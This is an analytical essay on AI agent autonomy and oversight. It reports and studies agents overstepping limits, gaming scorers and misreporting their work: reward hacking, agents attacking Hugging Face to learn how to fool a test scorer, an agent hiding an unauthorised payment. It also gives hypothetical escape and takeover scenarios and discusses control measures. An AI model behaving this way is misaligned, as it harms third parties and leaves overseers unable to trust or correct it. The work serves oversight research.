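Without these assumptions, the figures can change substantially. If the agent picks one plan in 90% of runs and each of the other ten in 1%, the entropy is only 0.80 bits. An agent that always judges the same plan to be best scores zero, the same as an agent with a closed instruction, even though it chose the plan itself. An observer would have to test both agents on many different accounts to distinguish them. Trivial choices also count too much. If the agent can also choose between two file names for its report, and picks each equally often for its own reasons, its score rises from 3.46 to 4.46 bits. This one-bit gain is more than half of what the agent loses when the company protects the backups.

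The score also depends on what the observer includes in *G*. If the finance director writes the ranking and the agent copies it into its records, the ranking will predict the plan perfectly, and the agent will get credit for the director's choice unless *G* includes her message. But *G* can't include everything in the environment. The assessment a deterministic program makes follows completely from its starting state and what it has read, so an observer who knew both would learn nothing more from the assessment, and the score would be zero. The adapted measure therefore takes only the principal's instructions as given and lets the facts of the account vary.

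Shared decisions raise another difficulty. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) discusses cases in which a system and its environment determine the next state only together. Suppose the agent prefers one of two plans, and the company's message tells it to use either that plan or the other one, with all combinations equally likely. Neither the preference nor the message alone predicts the plan. If an observer already knows the message, the agent's preference supplies one bit, which is the whole choice, but the same is true of the message if the observer already knows the preference. The formula therefore gives the agent full credit for a decision to which the company contributed equally.

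An agent may also partly shape its own environment. In a working paper on the same proposal, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues say that their measure works well when a system can't influence its environment at all, but that an observer should ignore the environment when the system fully controls it. The cloud-bill agent is between these extremes because it changes the account that it later reads.

Researchers have applied such measures in simpler settings. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* provides an algorithm for calculating Bertschinger and colleagues' measures. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* compares several candidate measures and warns that their values depend on the tasks an observer samples, so they aren't intrinsic properties of the agent. It also notes that two agents with identical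 inputs and outputs must receive the same score on a common measure of how strongly sensors and actions are linked. The lookup table described earlier would therefore score as high as a planner that behaved the same way.

An agent that can write its own programs may never produce the same plan twice, so an observer would have to group similar plans before estimating any probabilities. The choice of grouping affects the result. Sorting the 11 plans only by whether they keep the backups would reduce the score of the first agent in the table from 3.46 bits to 0.85.

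## What goes wrong when the system picks the means, and who is held responsible?

If the cloud-bill agent cuts the bill to $40,000 by switching off the backups, it has done what the company asked, and the harm comes entirely from the method. The home-care robot went wrong in the same way when it cooked the cat to provide the dinner its owner wanted.

Failures of this kind take at least three forms. In specification gaming, the agent satisfies the literal wording of a goal by means that the goal's author did not want. A side effect is damage to something that the goal doesn't mention and nobody thought to protect. In a scope violation, the agent goes beyond what its principal authorised.

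| Failure | What the company said about the method | What the cloud-bill agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Nothing, and its stated goal only stands in for what it wants | Pays in advance, so that the next invoice is $0 |
| Side effect | Nothing, because it didn't foresee the damage | Shuts down the test servers at night and ruins another team's week-long test |
| Scope violation | "Leave the backups alone" | Switches off the backups |

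When an agent games its specification, the company doesn't get the result it wanted. When an agent causes a side effect, the company gets that result but loses something else. A scope violation may do no damage, but the company can no longer rely on the limits it sets. Clearer instructions might have prevented the first two failures in the table, but not the switched-off backups, because the instructions already included the limit the agent broke.

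### A copied program, an outage and a missing expense

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case of specification gaming. An agent in training was supposed to recreate a software package. Instead, it found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. It had first asked itself whether this was allowed and decided, "We just need solve. Fine."

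OpenAI calls this reward hacking, because the stated goal in training is a reward. The behaviour is at least a decade old. In an early example, a program playing a boat-racing game repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI reports that the newer cases are more elaborate, and that they became more frequent during one training run because training rewarded them. An agent's choice of means can therefore depend on what it learned earlier, even if it learns nothing during the task.

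On 4 July 2026, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents brought down an internal service that supplied them with software. The outage looks like a side effect, because it cut the agents off from a service they were using, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to cause it. But the agents were already misusing the service, so this isn't a pure example of a side effect.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions another possible case. OpenAI found more than 50 instances in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing websites. Engadget doesn't give the agents' reasons, but if an agent did this only to put an image where another tool could reach it, the loss of privacy was a side effect.

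Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, describes a small scope violation by a research agent, which spent test cryptocurrency without permission and then left this out of its report. The omission matters more than the spending, because a principal can't object to a step they don't know about.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented scope violation began in early July 2026, when OpenAI ran a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent's goal was to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI also restricted the means by telling the agents to use only one specified weakness and warning that any other approach would fail.

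The benchmark's makers estimated that roughly 30–40% of the tasks were impossible under that restriction. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves came from those 198.

OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Around 95% of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

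In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets and hadn't known that they were hacking. METR's later account differs on both points. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident.

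The scorer OpenAI used didn't run the check the agents expected. They could have passed by just submitting the flags, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task. They joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Others refused, and OpenAI quotes some that left the board because they considered the activity wrong. One agent stopped because it had no permission to touch an outside company's systems. Another then posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

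The incident combines two of the failures. The agents tried to get a pass mark they hadn't earned, which is specification gaming, and they broke limits they knew about in the process.

METR inferred the agents' motives from their messages and written reasoning. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on the questions. The researchers relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so its account may be too charitable.

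### A cancelled release and a lawsuit

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, it acted beyond its authorised task without checking back. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it misreported what it had done.

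According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

The cloud bill example shows why these aims conflict. The agent finds that it can't sign the contract without the finance department's approval. Writing the forecast that finance wants is a good way to deal with this obstacle, and signing without approval is a bad one. An agent that has learned only to overcome obstacles would treat both as ways to proceed.

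In mid-October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that further incidents had involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but had taken months to discover and disclose them. In November, *OpenAIs KI-Agent versucht, Mails an Dritte weiterzuleiten* (2026) described an agent that was only supposed to create a document but tried to forward e-mails to third parties.

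On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and had disclosed only 27 of those cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Bonta argues that users, outside platforms and other organisations on the internet shouldn't have to pay to contain such attacks.

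Much of the case concerns what OpenAI's staff did rather than what its agents did. The state says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but that OpenAI took the activity for part of the evaluation and let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had already reported that OpenAI missed several warnings, according to the company's own technical report. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematic neglect and says the suit singles it out for a risk that all large developers face.

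OpenAI's tests after the incident also bear on its responsibility. The company had run ExploitGym without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions. The agents chose to attack infrastructure, but OpenAI's set-up greatly affected how likely they were to do so.

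### Harm without goals of its own

None of these incidents required an agent to invent a final goal. One argument in the debate on AI risk goes further and holds that even catastrophic harm doesn't require it. The argument uses four imagined systems, all set in 2028:

- **A trading system.** A financial firm tells a model to trade with a fixed sum. The model has access to the firm's data and finds that some of the most profitable strategies are illegal, such as trading ahead of customers' orders. Staff look over the trades but can't follow the reasoning, so nobody notices.
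- **A kidnap plan.** A criminal group asks a system for a plan to force a government to release a prisoner, and wants to see the plan before anyone carries it out. The system decides to test the plan and arranges the abduction of a stranger. The group then drops the idea and shuts the system down, leaving the victim locked in a room that nobody knows about.
- **An escaped model.** Testers in a laboratory ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself. It succeeds without their knowledge. The copy works out what an autonomous AI would do, concludes that such a system must be hostile, and starts to hide and gather resources.
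- **A system told to choose its goals.** Its builders want it to be self-aware and to set goals for itself. It picks harmless-looking ones, such as earning money and making its parts more reliable. It consults its builders less and less, and eventually controls almost all the capital in the world.

The trading system does what the firm asked, and the firm is probably negligent. The kidnap is an accident during a crime. The other two systems also follow instructions, including the one that chooses its goals. The conclusion is that known kinds of failure and careless use are enough for disaster, and that asking whether a system is "really" autonomous mostly distracts from the danger.

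The scenarios support the claim that a system can do serious harm while pursuing somebody else's goal, but the July incident is better evidence because it happened. The scenarios also can't show how likely such harm is. The last one is a weak example of a system without goals of its own, because its builders' instruction is so broad that it excludes almost nothing. In the terms used here, everything that system does is a means to carry out the instruction, but this description hides the fact that no person chose any particular result.

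A critic could also reply that self-chosen goals would change how large the harm is and how long it lasts. A cloud-bill agent has a reason to stop at $40,000, and the company can cancel the task. An agent with its own final goal might have no stopping point and might resist anyone who tried to give it one, for the reasons in the finality argument.

The July incident gives this reply some support. METR found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators it had identified. A lack of useful results also played a part. Agents that run only as part of a test stop when the test ends, which wouldn't be true of a system that paid for its own servers.

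Other evidence from the incident suggests the opposite. The message board let agents continue earlier agents' work, and when OpenAI's repairs wiped one board, agents soon created another. So the effort outlasted individual runs, even though no agent had a lasting goal. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and information for the group. They had adopted goals from one another, which is hard to classify as choosing either means or a final goal.

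An assigned goal can be open-ended too. For example, "Generate money quickly" doesn't specify an amount at which the agent should stop. The size of the harm depends at least as much on what the agent can access and how long it runs as on who chose the goal. Self-chosen goals matter most for persistence, because a principal couldn't end the activity by withdrawing the task.

### Whom people blame

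The instruction "generate money quickly" comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a set of five experiments by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado. They recruited adults in Britain and the United States online. Participants read a short fictional case and rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the outcome, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen what happened. They also judged how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

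In the first study, 50 people read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system considers various options, decides to hack hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and causes millions of dollars in losses. On average, participants rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causality, and the AI 78 and Brown 45 for blame.

The second study varied who chose the goal and who chose the means. In one version, Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank, so he sets both. Another repeats the first study, with Brown setting the goal and the AI choosing the means. In the last version, Brown only mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign. The AI decides for itself to seek influence, and hacks the bank to pay for it.

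| Who chose | Causality: AI | Causality: Brown | Blame: AI | Blame: Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown chose goal and means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Brown chose the goal, the AI the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose goal and means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

When the AI chose the means, the judgment reversed. Brown's causality score fell by 31 points and his blame score by 37, while the AI's scores rose. When the AI also chose the goal, no score in the table changed by more than about three points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Participants treated the choice of means as the decisive step, although philosophers such as Totschnig regard the choice of goals as the defining feature of full autonomy.

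Two features of the study limit this conclusion. A difference that isn't significant may still exist. With just over 50 people in each group, Brown's true causality score could have been roughly 12 points lower when the AI also chose the goal. (The paper reports 159 recruits but groups that add up to 162, a discrepancy too small to affect the pattern.)

The other limit is more serious. Brown ordered a crime and was described as "a malicious user" when he chose the means, but he had made an innocent request when the AI chose them. The shift in blame may therefore reflect who introduced the wrongdoing as well as who chose the means. Researchers could separate the two by testing a case in which the user prescribes lawful means that turn out to cause harm.

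### Swapping the roles and adding the developer

In the third study, with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI gives the instruction and Brown hacks the bank, either because the AI told him to or because he chose that method himself. The table compares the causality scores with those from the second study.

| Part in the story | When a human plays it | When the AI plays it |
|---|---|---|
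| Orders the hacking | 82 | 56 |
| Carries out that order | 84 | 62 |
| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Chooses to hack the bank | 93 | 80 |

When one party asked only for money, the party that chose to hack the bank scored higher, whether human or AI. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, the human scored higher in either role. In every role, a human also scored higher than an AI did. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order, so a human who obeys seems to share the intention behind it. The comparison is between separate groups of people recruited for different studies, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

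The fourth study, again with 160 participants, added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated Brown 86 for causality, the developer 78 and the AI 54. The difference between Brown and the developer was not quite statistically significant. Participants rated the developer highest for foreseeing the harm.

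In the version where the AI chooses the means, the developer had failed to test the system properly, and Brown had gone out to buy groceries while it worked. Participants judged that the developer caused the outcome about as much as the AI did. Adding a second responsible human reduced the blame on Brown, whose scores were significantly lower than in the second study even though the story now included his failure to supervise. The AI's scores barely changed.

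The last study divided the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, and 80 people read each version. When Brown had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78 for causality, the language model 69 and Brown 25. They seem to have considered both who chose the means and which component was closest to the harm, since the language model should have scored highest if only the choice of means had mattered.

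Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody can properly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous system does. Participants were willing to hold people responsible, above all the developer, but their ratings can't settle the moral question of whether the participants were right to do so.

Vignettes also make the task easier than it is in practice. The story states who decided what, whereas investigators of the July incident had to reconstruct this from more than a thousand transcripts. All five studies used the same bank and crime, and the participants had nothing at stake. Lawyers still have some reason to be interested in the results, because courts often rely on common sense to decide which of many causes counts in law.

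### Exceeding authority in law

The common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries, has long dealt with people who choose their own means when acting for someone else. Under the law of agency, a principal is bound by what an agent does with actual authority. That authority covers the principal's express instructions and whatever steps are reasonably necessary to carry them out. An instruction that leaves the method open therefore gives the agent wide but not unlimited authority to choose it.

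An agent who exceeds their actual authority may still bind the principal through apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. Suppose a human purchasing manager has signed a company's cloud contracts for years, and the company privately tells her to stop. If she signs another, the provider can probably hold the company to it, because the company never told the provider of the change. Without actual or apparent authority, the company is not bound unless it accepts the contract afterwards. If it doesn't, the manager may have to compensate the provider herself.

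Apparent authority has to come from the principal, so an agent can't create it by claiming to have it. The agent that waited for permission in July and proceeded when another agent posted "GO" gained no authority from that post, because nobody at OpenAI had given the other agent any to pass on.

For accidents and other wrongs, the related doctrine of vicarious liability makes employers answer for what employees do in the course of their work. Forbidding a method doesn't always protect the employer. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English court held the company liable after one of its drivers blocked a rival's omnibus, even though the company had forbidden this, because he was still doing his job when he did it. An employer is usually not liable when an employee goes off on business of his own, so the law already distinguishes between choosing improper means and pursuing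 a separate goal.

The main argument for applying these rules to AI is that a company that benefits from letting an agent choose the method should also bear the risk of a bad choice. The company could not avoid liability by pointing out that it never ordered the harmful step, or even that it had forbidden that step. The victim would not have to find the faulty line of code or the careless engineer.

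The main objection to applying the law of agency is that it assumes the agent is a person. A human agent agrees to act, owes duties to the principal and can lose money or a career by exceeding authority. An AI system can do none of this, so liability that would otherwise be divided between agent and principal would fall entirely on the principal, who might be the wrong party. If the cloud-bill agent switches off the backups against orders, agency law would place liability on the company that used it, even though the developer may have had far more influence over whether it follows orders. Critics therefore prefer to treat the system as a product or a tool, and to ask whether its maker and its user each took reasonable care.

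The two approaches can work together. Agency law suits an outsider's claim against the company whose agent signed a contract or damaged a server, while negligence and product liability are better suited to deciding how much of the loss the company can recover from the developer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and principal, so the choice of approach would affect what a claimant had to prove more than who had to pay.

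## What does each kind of independence require of human oversight?

Before giving an agent real work, a company can test it on sample tasks and use the results to predict its later behavior. The prediction is reliable only if the agent is still the same system and the later work resembles the samples. An agent's independent choice of means, its learning and its self-modification can each make the prediction unreliable in a different way, so they require different kinds of oversight.

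### What a test before deployment can establish

Suppose the company runs the cloud-bill agent on copies of 300 past accounts, and it never touches the backups. An agent that switched them off in a share *p* of accounts would pass all 300 tests with probability

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If *p* were 1%, this would be about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, which still allows ten failures in 1,000 accounts. This bound assumes that the 300 accounts are a random sample of the later ones and that the agent doesn't change.

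**An agent with frozen parameters** keeps the policy the company tested, but it may respond to a new account with a plan that never came up in testing. An account with 20 possible measures allows more than a million combinations, and 300 runs can reveal at most 300 of them. If the provider starts offering cheap storage in a country where the company can't legally keep customer data, the agent may move the data there. Runs on the old accounts couldn't have revealed this because none of those accounts offered the option.

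**An agent that learns** can drift from the tested system. In the notation used earlier, the 300 results came from θ, but the company is now running θ′. A single update may make no visible difference, but a year of nightly updates can add up to a large one.

**An agent that modifies itself** may replace the tested system in one step. The cloud-bill agent could delete the line it added to protect the backups, and the 300 results would then come from a program that is no longer running.

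### Frozen parameters and changing behaviour

Even with frozen parameters, an agent can behave differently if its tools or saved notes change. Suppose that during the tests the agent could read the backup settings but not change them, and that in May an engineer connects a tool that can change any setting. The agent can now carry out all 16 combinations of measures instead of only the eight that keep the backups. Similarly, if the agent saves a note that finance approved its last three requests without questions, it may stop waiting for an answer.

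Such effects can be large. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, edits to one agent's instructions made it much less likely to ask for missing information, even though its model's parameters did not change.

A system can get worse even when nobody has changed it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital in which one AI system scores each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first system's provider then updates it on a larger group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system may now perform worse, because a given score no longer indicates the same risk as it did when the alarm system's provider validated that system.

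The other two parts of the argument also have exceptions. A frozen spam filter loses accuracy as fraudsters change their wording, while one that its operator keeps retraining may stay as accurate as it was when tested. A just-in-time compiler constantly modifies the running program without changing its results, so earlier tests of those results remain valid.

The argument therefore works best if "the tested system" includes the model's instructions, memory, tools and permissions as well as its parameters. A company can't repeat 300 tests every time an agent saves a note, but it can run the tests with several sets of notes, restrict what the agent may save, and test again whenever someone adds a tool or widens a permission.

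### Matching the measures to the property

| Property | How the test loses its value | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of means | The agent uses a method that no test covered | Stated constraints, permissions, approval points, review of methods |
| Learning | The agent drifts away from the tested version | Monitoring, repeated evaluation |
| Self-modification | A different system takes over the work | Saved versions, sign-off before a change takes effect |

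When an agent chooses its own means, the company can give it constraints, such as "leave the backups alone", but the agent may misread or ignore them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Permissions are more reliable because the company's own systems enforce them. An agent whose account lacks permission to change backup settings can't change them directly, though it might still persuade another agent with that permission to change them.

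An approval point makes the agent wait for a person to agree, which is most useful before a step that is hard to undo, such as signing the contract. Afterwards, a reviewer should look at the method as well as the result, because a $40,000 bill looks the same whether the agent signed the contract or switched off the backups. The reviewer needs better evidence than the agent's own report, such as a log kept by the cloud provider, because one of OpenAI's research agents left an unauthorised payment out of its report.

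These measures are less suited to learning, because an agent can drift without breaking any rule or taking any step that needs approval. If its forecasts get slightly worse each month, each plan may still look reasonable. The company can detect the drift by running the agent on the same 300 accounts every month and comparing the results. It should also monitor live work, since the test accounts will gradually become less typical. It should keep the test accounts out of the records the agent learns from, or the agent might improve only on the test. The company also needs a rule for acting on the results, such as a forecast error at which it goes back to last month's parameters.

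With self-modification, monthly tests may come too late, because the agent could do a month's work with untested code. A safer arrangement lets the agent propose a change but not install it. The company runs the changed version on the test accounts, and a person approves it before it replaces the old version, which the company keeps. Restoring saved parameters also undoes everything useful the agent has learned since, so it's worth saving versions often.

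The agent must not be able to edit the tests, the logs or the sign-off procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a partial safeguard of this kind, since its agents couldn't edit the archive or the selection rule.

An agent with all three properties needs all three sets of measures. After approving the agent's new planning code, the company still doesn't know which plan that code will produce for an unfamiliar account, and the agent's behavior can drift even if the company approved this month's plan.

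### What control costs

Forbidding the agent to touch the backups rules out all but three of the 11 plans that reach the target. The agent can still bring the bill down to $40,000, but all three remaining plans include the one-year contract, so the company would keep its backups and give up its freedom to leave during that year.

The restrictions also interact. If finance must approve any contract, it can veto every plan that reaches the target, because deleting the snapshots and shrinking the servers would together save only $9,000. If an engineer separately forbids the agent to shrink servers, the only plan left is to delete the snapshots and sign the contract. The company has then moved from open delegation to nearly closed delegation, although nobody wrote out a plan or compared it with the alternatives.

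Approving every step also takes time. If an agent's task has 200 steps and each approval takes 30 seconds, a manager spends 100 minutes on approvals and may stop reading them carefully long before the end. Approving only the plan and the two or three steps that can't be undone would take a few minutes, and she would probably read each request more carefully.

Prescribing every step removes most of the reason to delegate. The manager would have to find the idle servers and compare the savings herself, which was the work she wanted the agent to do. The agent could still save her some typing, but the monthly script could do that too. Her list would also be out of date by the next day, for the reason Falcone and Castelfranchi gave about local conditions.

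### Adjusting autonomy while the agent works

The right amount of control may change over time. Research on adjustable autonomy, which Barber and Martin also pursued, looks for ways to change an agent's freedom while it works. *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) begins with two senses of "autonomy", self-sufficiency, which is an agent's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. An agent may have little self-direction even if it is highly self-sufficient, or a great deal even if it is a beginner.

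They then compare the actions possible in a situation with those the agent is able to take, those it is permitted to take, and those it is obliged to take. The cloud-bill agent might be able to take all four measures, be permitted to take three, and be obliged to send finance a forecast. Someone can adjust its autonomy by changing any of these sets, for example by giving it a new tool or withdrawing a permission. Adding an obligation, such as reporting each change within an hour, doesn't limit its options but makes its work easier to check.

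For example, the company could withdraw the agent's permission to shrink servers in the last week of the quarter and restore it on the first of the next month, without making the agent any less capable.

Shifting control between an agent and a person can cause problems in both directions. A manager who takes over a half-finished plan may not know what the agent has already done. An agent that hands a decision to a person may wait too long for an answer. If the provider's discount expires at six and the finance director is on a flight, waiting for her approval means losing the discounted contract. The company can prepare for this with a rule that specifies whom the agent should ask next and which steps it may take in the meantime.

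Someone also has to decide who can adjust the agent's permissions. If the agent can widen them itself, they no longer limit its choice of means.

### Capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn a similar distinction into a procedure for approving agents. They work at ExxonMobil, where staff already review AI projects for risk. Their framework rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the organisation allows it to do from A1 to A5.

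| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives results when someone calls it | A person carries out the task and calls the agent for parts of it |
| 2 | Helps people make decisions | The agent recommends and a person acts |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools for a task people have defined | The agent acts under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | People set the goal and limits but don't supervise the steps |
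| 5 | Runs an entire operation, monitoring and adapting | People set policies in advance and the agent decides within them |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can have. An agent at C4, for example, can have at most A4. Reviewers then consider the possible damage, whether people could reverse it, and who would be accountable. They use this to choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

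Asked to "find and fix data gaps", one of the company's systems locates a gap in data from drilling sensors, works out the cause from the logs and starts a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it breaks a goal into steps for several specialised agents. The company runs it at A3, so a person approves consequential actions and can step in. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data.

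Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It has capability level C3 but only permission level A2, so it may recommend equipment but not act. A part is hard to replace once it is deep in a well.

The framework addresses a weakness of the single scales discussed earlier, which often leave it unclear whether a low score means an agent can't do more or isn't allowed to. It also lets a company lower an agent's permission after a bad month without reassessing its abilities. But Zheng and colleagues' evidence comes only from two of their own company's systems, and they don't compare results with and without the framework.

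They suggest that organisations more concerned with learning or self-improvement could add capability levels. The framework mentions adaptation only at C5, so an agent that rewrote its tools might keep its C4 rating until someone reassessed it.

A single permission level for a whole agent can also be too coarse. Zheng and colleagues stress reversibility, and the cloud-bill agent's four measures differ greatly in how easily they can be reversed.

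| Measure | Can the company undo it? | Possible permission |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink idle servers | Yes, by enlarging them again | Act, then report |
| Delete old snapshots | No | Act after a person approves the list |
| Sign the contract | Not for a year | Act after finance approves |
| Switch off backups | Only the setting, not any data lost meanwhile | None |

With separate permissions, the agent can work quickly where mistakes are cheap.

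### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think that no safeguards would justify the highest level of autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users give an agent more control.

They distinguish five levels according to how much a model controls. At the first level, the model only produces text, which has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between prepared paths. At the third, it decides which tool to use, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

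Mitchell and colleagues then collected statements about the benefits and harms of agents and sorted them under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Greater autonomy can both help and harm some of these values. For example, a more autonomous agent can save a user more time, but may make more mistakes that take time to find. They conclude that greater autonomy only increases the risks to safety, privacy and security. An agent can combine individually harmless steps in a harmful way, and one that writes its own code can open a security gap that its developers had no chance to block. People who trust an agent may also give it access to more information, which makes any breach worse.

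Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommend semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. Their conclusion rests partly on the history of nuclear weapons. In 1980, they write, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another.

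Which agents count as fully autonomous depends on which of the paper's two definitions is used. Its table of levels includes any agent whose model creates and runs new code. That would cover coding agents, which do this routinely, and the cloud-bill agent when it writes a program to shut down the test servers at night. The text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent confined to a few test servers wouldn't meet that definition, however much code it wrote.

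A critic could reply that the danger depends less on who decides the steps than on what an agent can reach, how fast it acts and whether people can undo its actions. A simple router that chooses between "launch" and "wait" ranks near the bottom of the scale but could start a war, while an agent that writes all its own code on an isolated computer can do little harm. Human control also has limits, since an approver who clicks "yes" 200 times may protect nobody, and a car's emergency brake is useful because it acts before the driver can. On this view, regulators should limit access and require evidence that each use is safe instead of forbidding a level of autonomy.

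This reply is persuasive against a ban based on the table, because the table doesn't measure access or reversibility. It is less persuasive against the narrower claim about agents without constraints. An agent that can write and run anything may be able to extend its own access, so access limits protect people only while the agent can't remove them. The critic's safeguards are predefined constraints, which Mitchell and colleagues would presumably welcome.

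Mitchell and colleagues mention other reasons for building fully autonomous agents, including that such agents might teach us about human intelligence or compensate for human error. Their answer is that even artificial general intelligence should remain under some human control. Their method can identify kinds of harm, but it can't show how often each kind occurs or whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

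### Autonomy and adaptiveness in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, separates autonomy from learning in its definition of an AI system. Under Article 3(1), an AI system must be designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain both terms, but they aren't binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (paragraph 7).

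Paragraph 14 describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. Paragraph 20 makes this a necessary condition, but the threshold is low because paragraph 17 excludes only systems that work solely with full manual involvement. Under paragraph 18, a system can qualify even if a person must supply every input, as long as it generates an output that no one has specified exactly.

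Autonomy in this sense doesn't require a choice of means. Paragraph 33 uses a spam filter as an example of an AI system, although the filter makes no plans. It is less clear whether the route planner counts as an AI system, because paragraph 39 lists search and optimisation among AI techniques, while paragraph 42 excludes some systems that improve established optimisation methods.

Paragraph 22 describes autonomy and adaptiveness as distinct but closely related. Adaptiveness means self-learning that allows a system's behaviour to change while in use, so the same input may produce a different result. Paragraph 23 makes adaptiveness optional, so a model with frozen parameters can still be an AI system.

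The guidelines don't say whether an agent's saved notes count as part of its input. If the input is only the company's request to cut the bill, an agent with new notes may give a different result for the same input, which looks like adaptiveness. If the notes are also part of the input, then only the input has changed. This is the earlier dispute about in-context learning, now raised as a legal question.

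### Human oversight and systems that keep learning

The Act's stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain products, and systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that cuts an ordinary company's cloud bill probably isn't high-risk, however freely it chooses its plan, because the classification depends on what the system is used for, not how autonomous it is.

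Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Under paragraph 21 of the guidelines, providers (the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed) should likewise consider the level of autonomy when they devise oversight measures. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults and resist the tendency to trust its output too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

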